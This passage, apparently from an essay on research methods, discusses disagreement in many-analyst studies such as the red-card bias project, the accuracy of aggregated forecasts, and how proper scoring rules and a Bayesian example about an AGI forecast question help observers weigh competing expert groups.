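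Finding the choice that divides people also helps. During the red-card project, one team leader noticed that several teams might have found no significant effect because they had controlled for players' clubs and leagues. The data listed only each player's club and league at the time of collection, although many players had changed clubs during their careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to repeat their analyses without them, and let the teams decide whether to revise their final models. The analysts could then argue about whether these variables belonged in the model, which is easier to settle than whether referees are biased.

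Training may correct plain errors, but it seems less useful when several methods are defensible. In both many-analyst projects, differences in expertise explained little of the variation in results.

Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy even when no forecaster changes their mind. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not outperform a simple rule that extended existing trends.

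Scoring forecasts by a strictly proper measure, such as squared error, gives people a reason to report what they believe. Scores also help observers decide whom to trust, but only on questions that have answers, and some answers are much more informative than others. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the specialists put it at 9%. Suppose an observer thinks the two groups are equally likely to have the better model of AI progress. A yes should make the observer 90% confident in the specialists' model, while a no should lower that confidence only from 50% to 48%.
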